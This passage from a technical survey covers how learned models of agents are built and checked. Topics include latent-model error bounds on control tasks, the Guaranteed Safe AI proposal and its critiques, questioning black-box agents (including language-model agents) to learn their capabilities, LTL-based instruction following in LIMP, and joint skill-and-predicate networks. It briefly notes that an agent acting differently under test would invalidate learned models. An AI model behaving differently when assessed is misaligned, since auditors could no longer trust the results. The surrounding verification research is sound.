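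Randomness in the latent model also inflates the estimate, as Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge, and more data can't fix this. If an action leads to two codes with equal probability, and the model predicts exactly that, the true loss is zero. But the estimate is 0.5, because the model assigned a probability of 0.5 to whichever code follows.

### Results on five control tasks

Both papers use the same five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car out of a valley, swinging up a two-link arm, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a pendulum. The distilled policies generally recovered the performance of the originals. In the 2023 paper, Delgrange and colleagues report the following figures for γ = 0.99. The column with the bound applies the formula to their estimated losses:

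| Task | State variables | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound on event values | Verified failure value | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 4 | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.71 |
| Car in valley | 2 | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.84 |
| Two-link arm | 6 | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.22 |
| Spacecraft | 8 | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.33 |

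The latent models are compact. A grid with 30 cells along each of the spacecraft's eight axes would have about 656 billion cells, 40 million times the number of codes in the latent model. Their reward losses are also small, between 0.005 and 0.035.

Failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle in the pole task, and ending the episode before a safe landing in the spacecraft task. The checker computed these values correctly for the latent models, but every bound in the table is far above 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the real spacecraft fails every time.

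Discounting also makes some of the values look better than they are. The two-link arm fails if the episode ends before it reaches its target. Episodes of this task usually stop after 500 steps, and a failure that late is weighted by only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, so even an arm that never reached its target would get a very low failure value.

The last column gives better evidence that the models are useful. It compares the discounted return predicted by the latent model with the average return of the same policy in the real environment. If the rewards are scaled as the theory assumes, returns lie between −50 and 50, so the differences are at most a few percent of that range. But they were measured from only one starting point and concern reward, not the probability of failure.

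Testing the policy directly can give a much stronger guarantee, as with DARSY's car in the valley. The 33,400 steps needed to estimate the losses are enough for 334 episodes of 100 steps. If none ends in failure, the failure rate is below 1.6% with 99.5% confidence. The latent model is still useful because it lets people ask new questions about the policy without running the robot again, and a planner can use it as a building block.

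### Averages over the policy's own states

Like SkillWrapper's bound, the guarantee limits an average. If the robot is at the top of the stairs in one step out of 1,000, a completely wrong model of that spot adds at most 0.001 to the transition loss.

The theory does contain a statement about individual states. If two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ share a code, their values differ by at most

(γ*L*ₚ / (1 − γ)) · (1/ξ(*s*₁) + 1/ξ(*s*₂))

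where ξ(*s*) is the share of time that the policy spends in *s*. For rare states this is enormous. In a continuous space, the share for any single point is usually zero, so the formula gives no bound at all.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead bound the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps from every starting state. Their interval model over-approximates the policy's behavior, but building it requires a known model of the environment.

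The losses also depend on the environment that produced the samples. If someone waxes the floor, the old estimates no longer apply, and the distilled policy must run on the waxed floor before anyone can compute new ones. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned predictive models, Yu (2026) likewise argues that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that such a model is safe to use.

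### What happens when the policy changes

A latent model would be more useful if an agent could use it to find a better policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. One action leads to a region where every reward is negative, and the agent's current policy almost never takes it. Because the recorded data contain hardly any visits to this region, the model can predict a reward of 20 there while barely increasing its average loss. The best policy in the model then always takes that action, and the real agent does worse than before.

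The encoder can cause a similar problem. In a small maze from the same paper, two corridors end in cells that look equivalent as long as the agent always moves right. But moving up brings a large reward in one cell and a large penalty in the other. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, gave both cells nearly the same code and settled at a return of about 4.8. The paper's algorithm, DeepSPI, encoded them differently and reached about 8.

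Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound that also covers policies close to the one that collected the data. Let *D* be the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state. If *D* < 1/γ, the returns in the model and in the real system differ by at most

*N* · (*L*ᵣ/γ + *KL*ₚ) / (1/*D* − γ)

where *N* is the average episode length. The new policy must also stay within a lower limit on these ratios, and it can't use an action that the old policy never took. With γ = 0.99, *D* must be below 1.0101, so an action that the old policy chose 10% of the time may rise to at most about 10.1%. A larger change requires many small updates, with the losses measured again after each one.

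In practice, DeepSPI doesn't enforce this limit. Like PPO, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage, which is usually 10% or 20% in PPO implementations. The theorem allows only 1% at γ = 0.99. In tests on 57 Atari games, DeepSPI matched or exceeded PPO and an earlier method with latent models, with lower transition losses. A variant that learned its policy only from the model's predictions made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than the other methods'.

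### Planning over rooms

A planner can also leave the policies as they are and choose when to use each one. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) divide an environment into rooms and train one policy for each room and exit. Each policy has to get the agent out through its exit without hitting anything. A single training process now produces both the latent model and the policy, so there is no large network to distil afterwards.

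A second, much smaller model describes the building. Its states record which room the robot is in and which door it entered by, and its actions are the exits. The entrance matters because a policy that is safe from the north door may have to cross a dangerous spot from the east door. The probability that an action succeeds is the discounted value of the room's policy, and these values multiply along a route. A detour through two rooms with values of 0.92 each, or about 0.85 overall, is therefore better than a direct corridor with a value of 0.80.

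A plan of this kind is a list of rooms and exits, which a person can compare with a floor plan. Each policy serves as a skill, and its latent model provides the probability which Konidaris and colleagues estimated with classifiers.

For this purpose, the planner needs the value at the door where the robot enters, not an average over all the states it visits. Delgrange and colleagues derive a bound for the start of an episode:

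|*V* − *V̄*| ≤ *NL*ₚ / (1 − γ)

If one in every *N* of the robot's steps is at the start of an episode, the error at those steps can be up to *N* times the average error. With episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, a bound of 0.1 requires a transition loss of 0.00001.

The results were much better than such a bound would suggest. In a grid world with moving obstacles, a single deep reinforcement learning policy never learned to reach a distant target, even with extra rewards along the way. The planner, using its room policies, reached the target with high probability, and its success rates were close to the model's predictions.

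### World models built for verification

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making verification part of learning, but reports no experiments. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. Researchers usually train a policy first and check it afterwards, so the check becomes outdated when the policy or the environment changes. Delgrange wants agents to keep estimating their world model's error as they act, and to use the estimate to limit how far ahead they plan.

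The paper's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. A verifier that tracked where the model had enough data would mark the route as uncertified. No current method does this in general. Delgrange writes that current error estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution.

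For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange proposes that a language model write a small world model as a program for a model checker. The checker would test the program against the task and report problems, and the language model would revise it. People could read such programs more easily than seven unnamed bits. But if the language model leaves out the forklifts, the checker will still approve a plan that takes the shortcut. Delgrange lists inconsistent programs, slow verification and accumulating errors as open problems.

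The proposal is close to a broader one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model should include all future effects relevant to the specification, and over-approximate them where feasible. DARSY's interval models fit this description within the limits of their simulators, but latent models don't, because they predict typical behavior and may leave out rare dangers.

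The main objection is that the world model is the hard part. A verifier can prove a statement about a model, but someone still has to show that the model includes everything relevant. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's authors, names a critique by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial critiques. In the discussion of the post, one reader asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and a commenter called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations could be both sound and informative.

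The results on the five control tasks support this objection for latent models. The bounds are vacuous even with at most eight state variables, a perfect simulator and unlimited data. Interval models do better, but only on systems with a few dimensions.

Supporters reply that a guarantee can be valuable even if the model is incomplete. Engineers verify aircraft controllers against simplified models, and proofs in cryptography rest on unproven assumptions. Some supporters agree that building the world model may be the hardest part, and conclude that research should start there. Others expect it to be hard, but no harder than the problems facing other approaches to AI safety.

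Another reply is that the system can monitor for signs that its model is wrong and switch to a safe mode. Latent models make this easy, because after every step a robot can compute the probability its model assigned to the new code. On a waxed floor, a series of improbable steps would show that the model is wrong. At the top of the stairs, however, the first improbable step may already be the fall. The commenter who called the claims risible also favors monitoring, but argues that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no use for monitoring.

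A more modest defence in the same discussion is that the plan should bring real benefits in software security, where AI could help find and fix weaknesses, even though much of the plan is immature and parts of it may work only with AI systems so capable that the plan would no longer matter. The modelling problem is smaller in software security than for a robot among people, because the program being examined is already a precise description of much of what has to be modelled.

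## Questioning a black-box agent to learn a model of what it can do

The learned models described so far came from an agent's developers or from the agent's own exploration. Someone who buys a household robot usually has neither its code nor its training data, and may give it tasks that nobody tested. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Srivastava and Verma, 2025) points out that conventional verification relies mainly on the designer, because the designer knows the program and the specification. The designer can no longer fill that role when a robot takes its tasks from the user and keeps learning after delivery.

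Since 2019, a group at Arizona State University has worked on programs that assess black-box agents by questioning them. The user supplies the predicates, and the program uses the agent's answers to build a symbolic model in the user's terms.

### Finding a question that separates two models

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) defines a question as a starting state and a plan. The agent runs the plan in a simulator, and the answer is the number of steps it completed and the state it ended in. The agent doesn't need to know the user's vocabulary, because the assessor uses the user's definitions to work out which predicates are true from the simulator's state. The agent supplies only the names and parameters of its actions.

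The difficulty is the number of possible models. An action may require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, and it may then make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of the nine combinations are redundant because the action would set the predicate to the value it already requires. That leaves seven options for each pair of action and predicate, so two actions and five predicates allow 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, models.

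Suppose the assessor knows that `unlock-door` requires `at-door`, and has two candidates for the full precondition:

| Start of the question | Model A: `at-door` and `holding-key` | Model B: `at-door` only |
|---|---|---|
| At the door, with the key | door unlocks | door unlocks |
| At the door, without the key | action can't run | door unlocks |

The first question can't distinguish the models because both models predict the same result, but the second can. If the robot unlocks the door without the key, model A is wrong. If it can't, model B is wrong, provided nothing else stopped it. But if the vocabulary also includes `lamp-on` and the lamp was off, the robot may have failed because it couldn't see the keyhole. The program therefore keeps both models after a failed run while other preconditions are unknown. It looks for a state in which the action works, then tests the differences between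 the two states one at a time.

An ordinary planner can find the questions. The program gives it a combined problem with two copies of every predicate, one for each candidate model. An action can run in this problem if either model allows it, and the goal is to reach a point where only one model allows the next action or where the two copies differ. The resulting plan is the question, and it may need several steps. For example, a model of a delivery truck might omit that a package leaves the depot when the truck loads it. That model predicts the truck can load the same package twice, but the real agent stops after loading it once.

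The program settles one predicate in one part of one action at a time, leaving the rest of the model open. When it discards a partial model, it also rules out every complete model that contains the same error, so the number of questions grows only with the number of actions times the number of predicates. In ten standard planning domains, the program needed between 17 questions (for a robot with three actions) and 535 (for a card game with ten actions).

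Verma and colleagues proved that the method always stops, and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own. The proof assumes that the agent is deterministic and doesn't change, that the assessor sees the full state, and that the user's predicates can express the agent's behavior in STRIPS form. The last assumption held automatically in the ten domains because the hidden agents ran on STRIPS-like models. The answers must also be correct, and since they come from the simulator, an error in the simulator becomes an error in the model. In two further tests the agent reported its states as images, and the program recovered the right model using image classifiers the researchers had written for each predicate. They left noisy classifiers to future work.

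Questioning the agent also helps avoid accidental preconditions, which Srivastava and Verma describe as a weakness of learning from recordings. For SkillWrapper's peanut-butter operator, an assessor with a simulator could start the robot without the jar and see whether it can still spread the peanut butter.

### Discovering what the agent can do

A user may learn very little from a list of an agent's actions. In a game modeled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the actions are keystrokes, but the user wants to know whether the agent can defeat the monster or fetch the key. That depends on how well the agent plans as well as on which keystrokes it can make. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) call these larger behaviors *capabilities* and have the program find them.

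The program gives the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through and translates them into the user's predicates. Many successive states have the same description, so it drops the repeats. Each remaining change from one description to the next becomes a candidate capability. The program then replaces particular objects with variables and merges candidates that match. One result, slightly simplified, is:

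```
(:capability c4
  :parameters (?player ?cell1 ?monster ?cell2)
  :precondition (and (alive ?monster) (next_to ?monster)
                     (at ?player ?cell1) (at ?monster ?cell2))
  :effect (and (clear ?cell2) (not (alive ?monster))
               (not (at ?monster ?cell2))
               (not (next_to ?monster))))
```

The name `c4` means nothing, but a reader who knows the predicates can see that it describes defeating the monster.

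To complete these descriptions, the program again designs questions for which two candidate models predict different answers. Because the agent has no command for running a capability such as `c4`, the program turns the sequence of capabilities into a series of complete game states and asks whether the agent can get from each state to the next.

The main guarantee is that every capability in the model is *realizable*, meaning that from every low-level state that satisfies the preconditions, some sequence of the agent's basic actions produces the listed effects. This is what the downward refinement property requires of a single operator. Besides the earlier assumptions, the proof requires *local connectivity*, which means that the agent can move between any two low-level states with the same symbolic description. The game's vocabulary omits the direction the player is facing, but local connectivity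 still holds because the player can always turn around. In the door example, a robot holding the key by the wrong end must be able to change its grip. If it can't, the model may wrongly indicate that the robot can unlock the door.

Realizability is also weaker than a user might expect. It requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exist, and the agent's own policy might never choose that sequence.

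### A test with human readers

Few methods in this field come with evidence that people understand the learned models. Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly split them into two equal groups. After everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game, one group read descriptions of the keystrokes and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Each participant chose a short summary for every description.

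Both groups then answered the same five questions. For each, participants saw two pictures of the game and chose which of five sequences of keystrokes or capabilities would lead from the first to the second. After the researchers removed participants who failed quality checks, 41 people remained in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group answered all five questions faster, with p-values below 0.05, and gave more correct answers.

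The summaries test comprehension more directly. All 43 people chose the right summary for four of the capabilities, including defeating the monster. Fewer did so for going to the door (91%) and picking up the key (84%). Most of those who got the last one wrong thought the description meant breaking the key.

Keystrokes were a rather weak baseline, since a route takes a dozen or so keystrokes but far fewer capabilities, and the longer options take more time to read. The study didn't compare learned descriptions with handwritten ones, and none of its participants had to find a mistake in a model, as an auditor must.

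### Agents with uncertain outcomes

A robot that sometimes drops things won't always respond the same way to the same question. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, therefore ask the agent to follow a policy several times. For a café robot, the policy might be to pick up an item if the arm is empty, carry it to the dishwasher and put it in. They use a policy because a fixed plan would fail at the first unexpected outcome.

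To design the questions, the program first ignores probabilities and considers only which outcomes are possible. It can then use a planner that handles actions with several possible outcomes to find a policy for which two candidate models make different predictions. After settling the preconditions and possible effects, the program estimates the probabilities by counting how often each effect occurs. In the café example, picking up an item works with probability 0.7, drains the battery with probability 0.2 and changes nothing with probability 0.1.

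Verma and colleagues call a model sound if the agent can make every transition the model allows, and complete if the model allows every transition the agent can make. A complete model is therefore an over-approximation of what the agent can do. Their theorem guarantees both properties if the vocabulary contains exactly the predicates of the agent's true model, but only soundness if some are missing.

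The estimated probabilities become exact as the number of runs per question goes to infinity, as long as there is a state from which all outcomes look different. (If one outcome is that the lamp goes out and another is that nothing happens, the two look the same in a room that is already dark.)

The experiments used five runs per question. In the four settings that allowed a comparison, the method needed at most 4% as many samples as an earlier program that explores by generating its own new goals. But rare outcomes take many more runs to find. It takes about 300 runs of a capability to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome whose probability is 1%. Until that outcome appears, estimating its probability by counting occurrences gives zero. The interval models avoid this by keeping the upper limit on the probability above zero.

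### Agents built on language models

Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, combine discovering capabilities with estimating probabilities. Their assessor keeps two models of the agent. The pessimistic one contains only transitions that have occurred, while the optimistic one also includes those the data haven't ruled out. If the robot has unlocked the door only in the light, the two models differ on what it can do in the dark. A tree search looks for a policy on which they differ strongly, and the agent runs that policy 25 times.

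They tried the method on several agents, including two that use language models to choose their actions. One moves through a small grid with keys, doors and lava, and the other controls a simulated robot arm:

| Language model | Capability | What the assessor found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, in the grid | go to the north-west | works 10% of the time; the agent also picks up a key and opens a door it doesn't need |
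| GPT-4.1-mini, in the grid | fetch the blue key | works 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when the agent starts near the key |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the arm | put the green block on the yellow one | works about 6% of the time; 40% of the time the arm picks up the whole tower |

Both are small models that newer ones have long overtaken, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. This kind of finding is still useful, because few users would guess that an agent can fetch a key from across the grid but not from next to it. The arm's failures also led the researchers to discover that its object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together.

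The true model of such an agent is unknown, so Bramblett and colleagues compared the learned model's predictions with new runs of the agent. In the grid, the error was about 60% lower than with randomly chosen questions. With the arm, it was only about 20% lower because the arm's behavior varied so much. For this comparison, they removed rules under which a capability never achieves its purpose, so the scores don't measure how well the model describes those failures.

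The pessimistic and optimistic models can agree while both are missing a possible outcome, so agreement alone isn't enough reason to stop questioning the agent. Bramblett and colleagues prove that models that agree are correct about which transitions are possible if the vocabulary is adequate and every possible outcome of every capability in every state has already occurred. (They state a later theorem without this last condition, but its proof assumes complete data.) If a robot falls once in 1,000 passes by the stairs and the assessor has watched only 25 passes, all safe, neither model contains the fall.

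### What the user's vocabulary can and can't express

For an auditor, the main advantage of these methods is that the user picks the predicates, and someone writes a test for each, before the model is learned. Nobody has to work out afterwards what a learned symbol means. Two users can also question the same agent in different terms, one asking about battery charge and the other about noise.

The definitions still need checking. Verma and colleagues give an example in which block *a* is on block *b* if it has the same horizontal position and a greater height. By this definition, the top block of a tower is "on" every block below it. A reader who takes `on` to mean direct contact would misread the model, and the program cannot detect that misreading.

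The user's vocabulary also limits what the assessor can find. The assessor discovered the grid agent's habit of opening an unnecessary door because the vocabulary included doors. It can't query the agent about anything the user left out, such as the vase in the hallway.

Missing predicates can also distort the rest of the model. The grid vocabulary gave locations only by quadrant. If success depends on the exact cell, a deterministic agent will seem to succeed at random, and its estimated success rate will depend on where in the quadrant the test runs started. The grid agent could also pick up the key from some quadrants but not from others with the same connections. Bramblett and colleagues therefore described each case separately instead of using general rules with variables, which gives an auditor more to read.

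### When the agent changes afterwards

All these guarantees depend on the agent behaving the same way in use as it did during the questioning. If it acted differently under test, the learned model would be accurate only for its test behavior. An update or a worn part can also make the model wrong.

*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery but needs a full charge after an update. Recordings of the updated rover may not reveal this lost ability, because a successful run doesn't show what the rover can no longer do. A new ability is easier to spot, since a single run can contradict the model of what the rover could do before the update.

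The program looks for indirect signs that the rover has lost an ability. It assumes that the rover always takes the shortest route to its goal, and compares the recorded route with the shortest one in the old model. If the old model contains a shorter route, something on that route no longer works. The program then asks questions only about the actions that seem to have changed.

In tests where half of the model had changed, updating the rover's model took 61 questions, while questioning from scratch took 316 to reach the same accuracy. But the updated model can be wrong, because the program had a single recording of ten steps and didn't ask about changes that left no trace in it. When more than half of the model had changed, accuracy was at least 70% in five of six domains, and after a complete change it could fall to about 50%. Questioning from scratch gave a fully correct model in every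 case. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much an agent must change before questioning from scratch becomes the better choice.

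## Robots that state the task as a formula and report their skills' effects

Questioning an agent before use can show what it can generally do, but not whether it has understood a particular request or whether a skill it just ran worked. Quartey presents a system for each problem. LIMP translates an instruction into a logical formula that the user can inspect, then plans a route that satisfies the formula. PACTS trains a skill to predict its own effects as it runs, so that a planner can follow its progress. In both systems, people supply the predicates, and the learned parts connect them to language, images and movement.

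### A formula for order and avoidance

A goal such as `not door-closed` describes only the end of a plan. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can also describe what happens along the way. In LTL, a run is a sequence of steps, and each condition is true or false at each step. Besides "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), LTL has operators for time. F *a* means that *a* is true now or at some later step. *a* U *b* ("*a* until *b*") means that *b* is true now or at some later step, and *a* is true at every step before that.

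Suppose the robot should fetch the key and then go to the door, staying off the stairs until it gets there:

(¬stairs) U (has-key ∧ ((¬stairs) U (at-door ∧ ¬stairs)))

The outer "until" keeps the robot off the stairs until it has the key, and the inner one does the same from then until the robot reaches the door. A program can turn the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that tracks progress. This one needs four states: waiting for the key, waiting for the door, success and failure. The planner looks for behavior that leads to the success state.

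The formula also accepts runs that the user may not want. The robot can visit the door first, go back for the key and return. It can also drop the key on the way to the door, because `has-key` only has to be true at one step. To rule out dropping the key, the inner part must require `has-key` to stay true until the robot reaches the door.

LIMP's planner accepts only *co-safe* formulas, which a robot can satisfy in a finite number of steps, whatever it does afterward. "Avoid the stairs until you reach the door" is co-safe, because the robot satisfies it by reaching the door without having used the stairs. "Never use the stairs" isn't, because a robot that has avoided the stairs so far might still use them later.

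### From an instruction to a route

Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, illustrate LIMP with a request to bring a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it, and to watch out for another robot in front of the toy. A large language model first writes an ordinary LTL formula that contains only the objects. It then rewrites the formula with three conditions that match the robot's skills: being near something, having picked it up, and having released it somewhere. With shortened names, the result is:

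F(near-toy ∧ F(picked-toy ∧ F(near-whiteboard ∧ ¬near-robot ∧ F released-toy)))

The full names include spatial descriptions, which can be nested, as in "the cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove". The robot has already driven around with a depth camera and built a three-dimensional map. Vision networks search the recorded images for every toy, whiteboard and robot, and a program places each one on the map. The program then keeps only the objects that fit the descriptions.

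These descriptions depend on a point of view. LIMP computes "in front of" relative to the map's origin, by comparing one coordinate of the two objects. A person on the other side of the room might mean a different whiteboard, but the formula would be the same. The user can view the chosen objects in 3D, but the system has no dialogue for correcting a wrong choice.

For each movement, the planner marks a point on the map as a goal if being there would advance the automaton as planned, and as an obstacle if it would lead to failure or an unwanted state. An ordinary path planner then finds a route. Quartey and colleagues call the resulting plan "correct-by-construction", which means correct for that formula, map and set of skills.

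### Results on 150 instructions

Quartey and colleagues compared LIMP with two other ways of using a language model. In NLMap-SayCan the model lists subgoals, and in Code-as-Policies it writes a program. All three used the same version of GPT-4 and had access to the same object descriptions, map and path planner, so the comparison mainly tests the use of a formula. A plan counted as successful if it met all the spatial and temporal constraints in the instruction:

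| Kind of instruction | Number | List of subgoals | Program | LIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 75% | 46% | 79% |
| Complex language | 25 | 96% | 68% | 76% |
| Simple pick-and-place phrases | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order and avoidance | 37 | 35% | 38% | 65% |
| Spatial descriptions with order and avoidance | 39 | 38% | 38% | 79% |

LIMP had the largest advantage where order and avoidance mattered. It also made the fewest mistakes about what to avoid, with an error rate of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the list of subgoals and 0.24 for the program. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct answer. LIMP did worse than the list on requests that require some guessing, such as one for a fruit the speaker might like.

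When a task is stated as a formula, a program can also detect impossible requests before the robot moves. One test instruction, for example, tells the robot to go to the counter but never visit it. If the instruction is translated correctly, the resulting automaton has no path to success.

Going by the percentages, LIMP produced successful plans for 118 of the 150 instructions, and the order of its subgoals matched the request in only 130. In the other 20, a planner could satisfy the formula and still do the wrong thing. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and newer models would probably translate more requests correctly, but a proof about the formula still wouldn't reveal the remaining mistakes.

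### When the formula misstates the request

LIMP therefore lets the user check the translation. It first lists the objects so the user can confirm they are the intended ones. It then describes the subgoals in plain English, using fixed rules to generate the text from the automaton. If the user rejects something and explains why, the language model writes a new formula.

The table above shows results without corrections. In a separate test, Quartey and colleagues found that corrections raised the share of successful plans within a few turns of conversation. The test measures whether the model can use a correction, but an auditor would also need to know how often users approve a wrong formula.

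The plush-toy formula contains a mistake of this kind. It requires the robot to be away from the other robot only at one moment, when it is at the whiteboard, so a route that passes close to the other robot on the way also satisfies the formula. A user probably wouldn't notice this from the English version. Under LIMP's rules, the subgoal would read that the robot should be near the whiteboard and not near the other robot, which a user could easily take to cover the whole trip.

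The planner may still keep its distance. Quartey describes the other robot as a constraint on the route. But under the published rule for marking points, a point becomes an obstacle only if being there leads to failure or an unwanted state, and passing the other robot does neither. In that case, any detour goes beyond what the formula guarantees. To cover the trip from the toy to the whiteboard, the formula needs an "until":

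F(near-toy ∧ F(picked-toy ∧ (¬near-robot U (near-whiteboard ∧ ¬near-robot ∧ F released-toy))))

In this version, though, no route satisfies the formula if the other robot stands so close to the toy that `near-robot` is true during the pick-up. The user then has to choose a smaller distance for "near".

### When the map is out of date

LIMP assumes that nothing has changed since the robot built its map, but the robot's own actions can make this false. In an example from the dissertation, the robot moves a ball from under a garden table to a spot beside a conifer, and is then told to put the ball on the table. A planner using the old map would produce a valid plan for fetching the ball from under the table, where it no longer is.

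The dissertation's third system, REALM, updates the map after each plan. In the garden study, it moved the ball to where the plan should have left it, then used images to fill in details such as the ground the ball had covered. The second plan correctly started from the ball's new position. But the actions were simulated, and an image generator produced the new views based on the ball's predicted position. If a real robot had dropped the ball halfway, images generated this way would still have matched the wrong map. Quartey notes that a physical robot would need fresh observations to correct such errors.

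Even with a correct formula and a current map, the robot's movements remain unchecked. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe movements or unrecoverable contact errors. They also list hidden preconditions as one way a sequence of subtasks can become unsafe. These problems appear only when the robot acts, so it needs a way to monitor its skills as they run.

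### One network for movements and predicates

A robot can learn a skill by imitating demonstrations, but a network that outputs only movements gives a planner no information about their effects. Designers often add a second network that infers predicates from camera images. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), Quartey and five co-authors instead train one network to output both movements and predicates, and call the resulting skills Predicate-Action Skills, or PACTS.

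The network takes the current observation *o* and generates a short sequence of future movements *x* and a matching sequence *z*. For each future step, *z* contains a number between 0 and 1 for every predicate, and a number near 1 means the predicate should be true. Each step of the training demonstrations has a label for every predicate. In simulation, the labels come from the simulator's internal state. For real recordings, a person marks predicates in a few frames, and a program carries each value forward until the next mark.

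In one version, the network learns by removing noise. The training program joins the two sequences into one, *y* = [*x*, *z*], and mixes in random noise ε to get a corrupted version *y*ᵏ, where *k* is the noise level. The network ε_θ then has to estimate the noise, with the loss

*L* = E ‖ε_θ(*o*, *y*ᵏ, *k*) − ε‖²

On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of movements and their predicted effects. A second version uses flow matching, another way to learn to turn noise into data.

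Generating the action and its predicted effect together matters when the same situation allows different actions. Suppose half of the demonstrations push a block into a left bin and half into a right bin. A separate predictor that sees only the starting image can at best give each bin a probability of 0.5, whichever way the robot is about to push. A joint model learns *p*(*x*, *z* | *o*) instead of the product *p*(*x* | *o*) · *p*(*z* | *o*), so it can pair a push to the left with "in left bin".

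### Chaining skills and replanning

Each skill has its own network. People write the operators in PDDL, and an ordinary planner chains them as follows:

1. Make a plan from the current symbolic state and select its first skill.
2. Have the skill's network generate movements and predicted predicates from the latest observation.
3. Carry out the first movement, or the first few, and take a new observation.
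4. Count each predicate as true if its predicted value exceeds 0.5, and use the result as the new symbolic state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the skill's listed effects are true or another stopping rule applies. Then plan again, unless the goal is true.

In one simulated run, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position behind a barrier. After it opened the barrier and began to push, the researchers closed the barrier again. The predicted predicates changed, the planner put the opening skill back into the plan, and the robot finished the task. None of the demonstrations had this shorter task as its goal. For a trial on a real robot, the researchers started with recordings of a robot packing four cubes. They divided these recordings into one skill per cube, and the planner could then have the robot pack only the red and yellow cubes. Both results are illustrations, with no success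 rate reported.

Because of the order of steps 3 and 4, the symbolic state comes from a prediction that the network made before the movement. The robot's new observation affects only the next prediction. If the last movement of `unlock-door` slips, the network may already have predicted `door-unlocked`, in which case the skill still ends as a success. If `door-unlocked` was the goal, the task ends without another check of the lock. If another skill follows, its network receives the new image and may correct the mistake.

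### Results on PushBarrier and RoboMimic

The researchers first trained single networks on whole tasks, without a planner. PushBarrier is a flat simulated world in which the robot presses a button to open a barrier, then pushes two blocks into marked positions. The RoboMimic tests are two simulated kitchen tasks with a robot arm. One baseline uses separate networks for movements and predicates. Another, tested only on PushBarrier, shares the part that processes observations but has two separate outputs. U-Nets and transformers are two standard network designs. Each cell gives the average of the highest reward reached over seven runs, followed by predicate accuracy:

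| Task | Training and design | Separate networks | Shared, two outputs | PACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushBarrier | noise removal, U-Net | 0.83, 79% | 0.77, 89% | 1.00, 94% |
| PushBarrier | noise removal, transformer | 0.45, 84% | 0.33, 85% | 0.58, 92% |
| PushBarrier | flow matching, U-Net | 0.31, 82% | 0.45, 85% | 0.56, 92% |
| PushBarrier | flow matching, transformer | 0.62, 75% | 0.45, 81% | 0.72, 92% |
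| RoboMimic | noise removal, U-Net | 0.93, 84% | | 0.96, 91% |
| RoboMimic | noise removal, transformer | 0.97, 88% | | 0.93, 88% |
| RoboMimic | flow matching, U-Net | 0.99, 88% | | 0.91, 82% |
| RoboMimic | flow matching, transformer | 0.97, 86% | | 0.89, 90% |

On PushBarrier, PACTS had the highest reward and accuracy in all four settings, although none of its gains in reward over separate networks reached twice their standard error. On RoboMimic, joint training lowered the reward in three of four settings, and both drops with flow matching were more than twice their standard error. Adding predicates to the output can therefore make an agent somewhat worse at the task, and the researchers acknowledge that predicting outcomes isn't necessary for a high reward on a fixed task.

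The accuracy figures apparently count a step as correct only if all predicates are right, because the error rates reported for single predicates are much lower. This stricter measure is the relevant one for a planner. The best PushBarrier network took 319 steps per run on average, so an accuracy of 94% leaves about 20 steps per run with a wrong symbolic state, and one such step can be enough to end a skill too early.

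### Whether predicted effects match the movements

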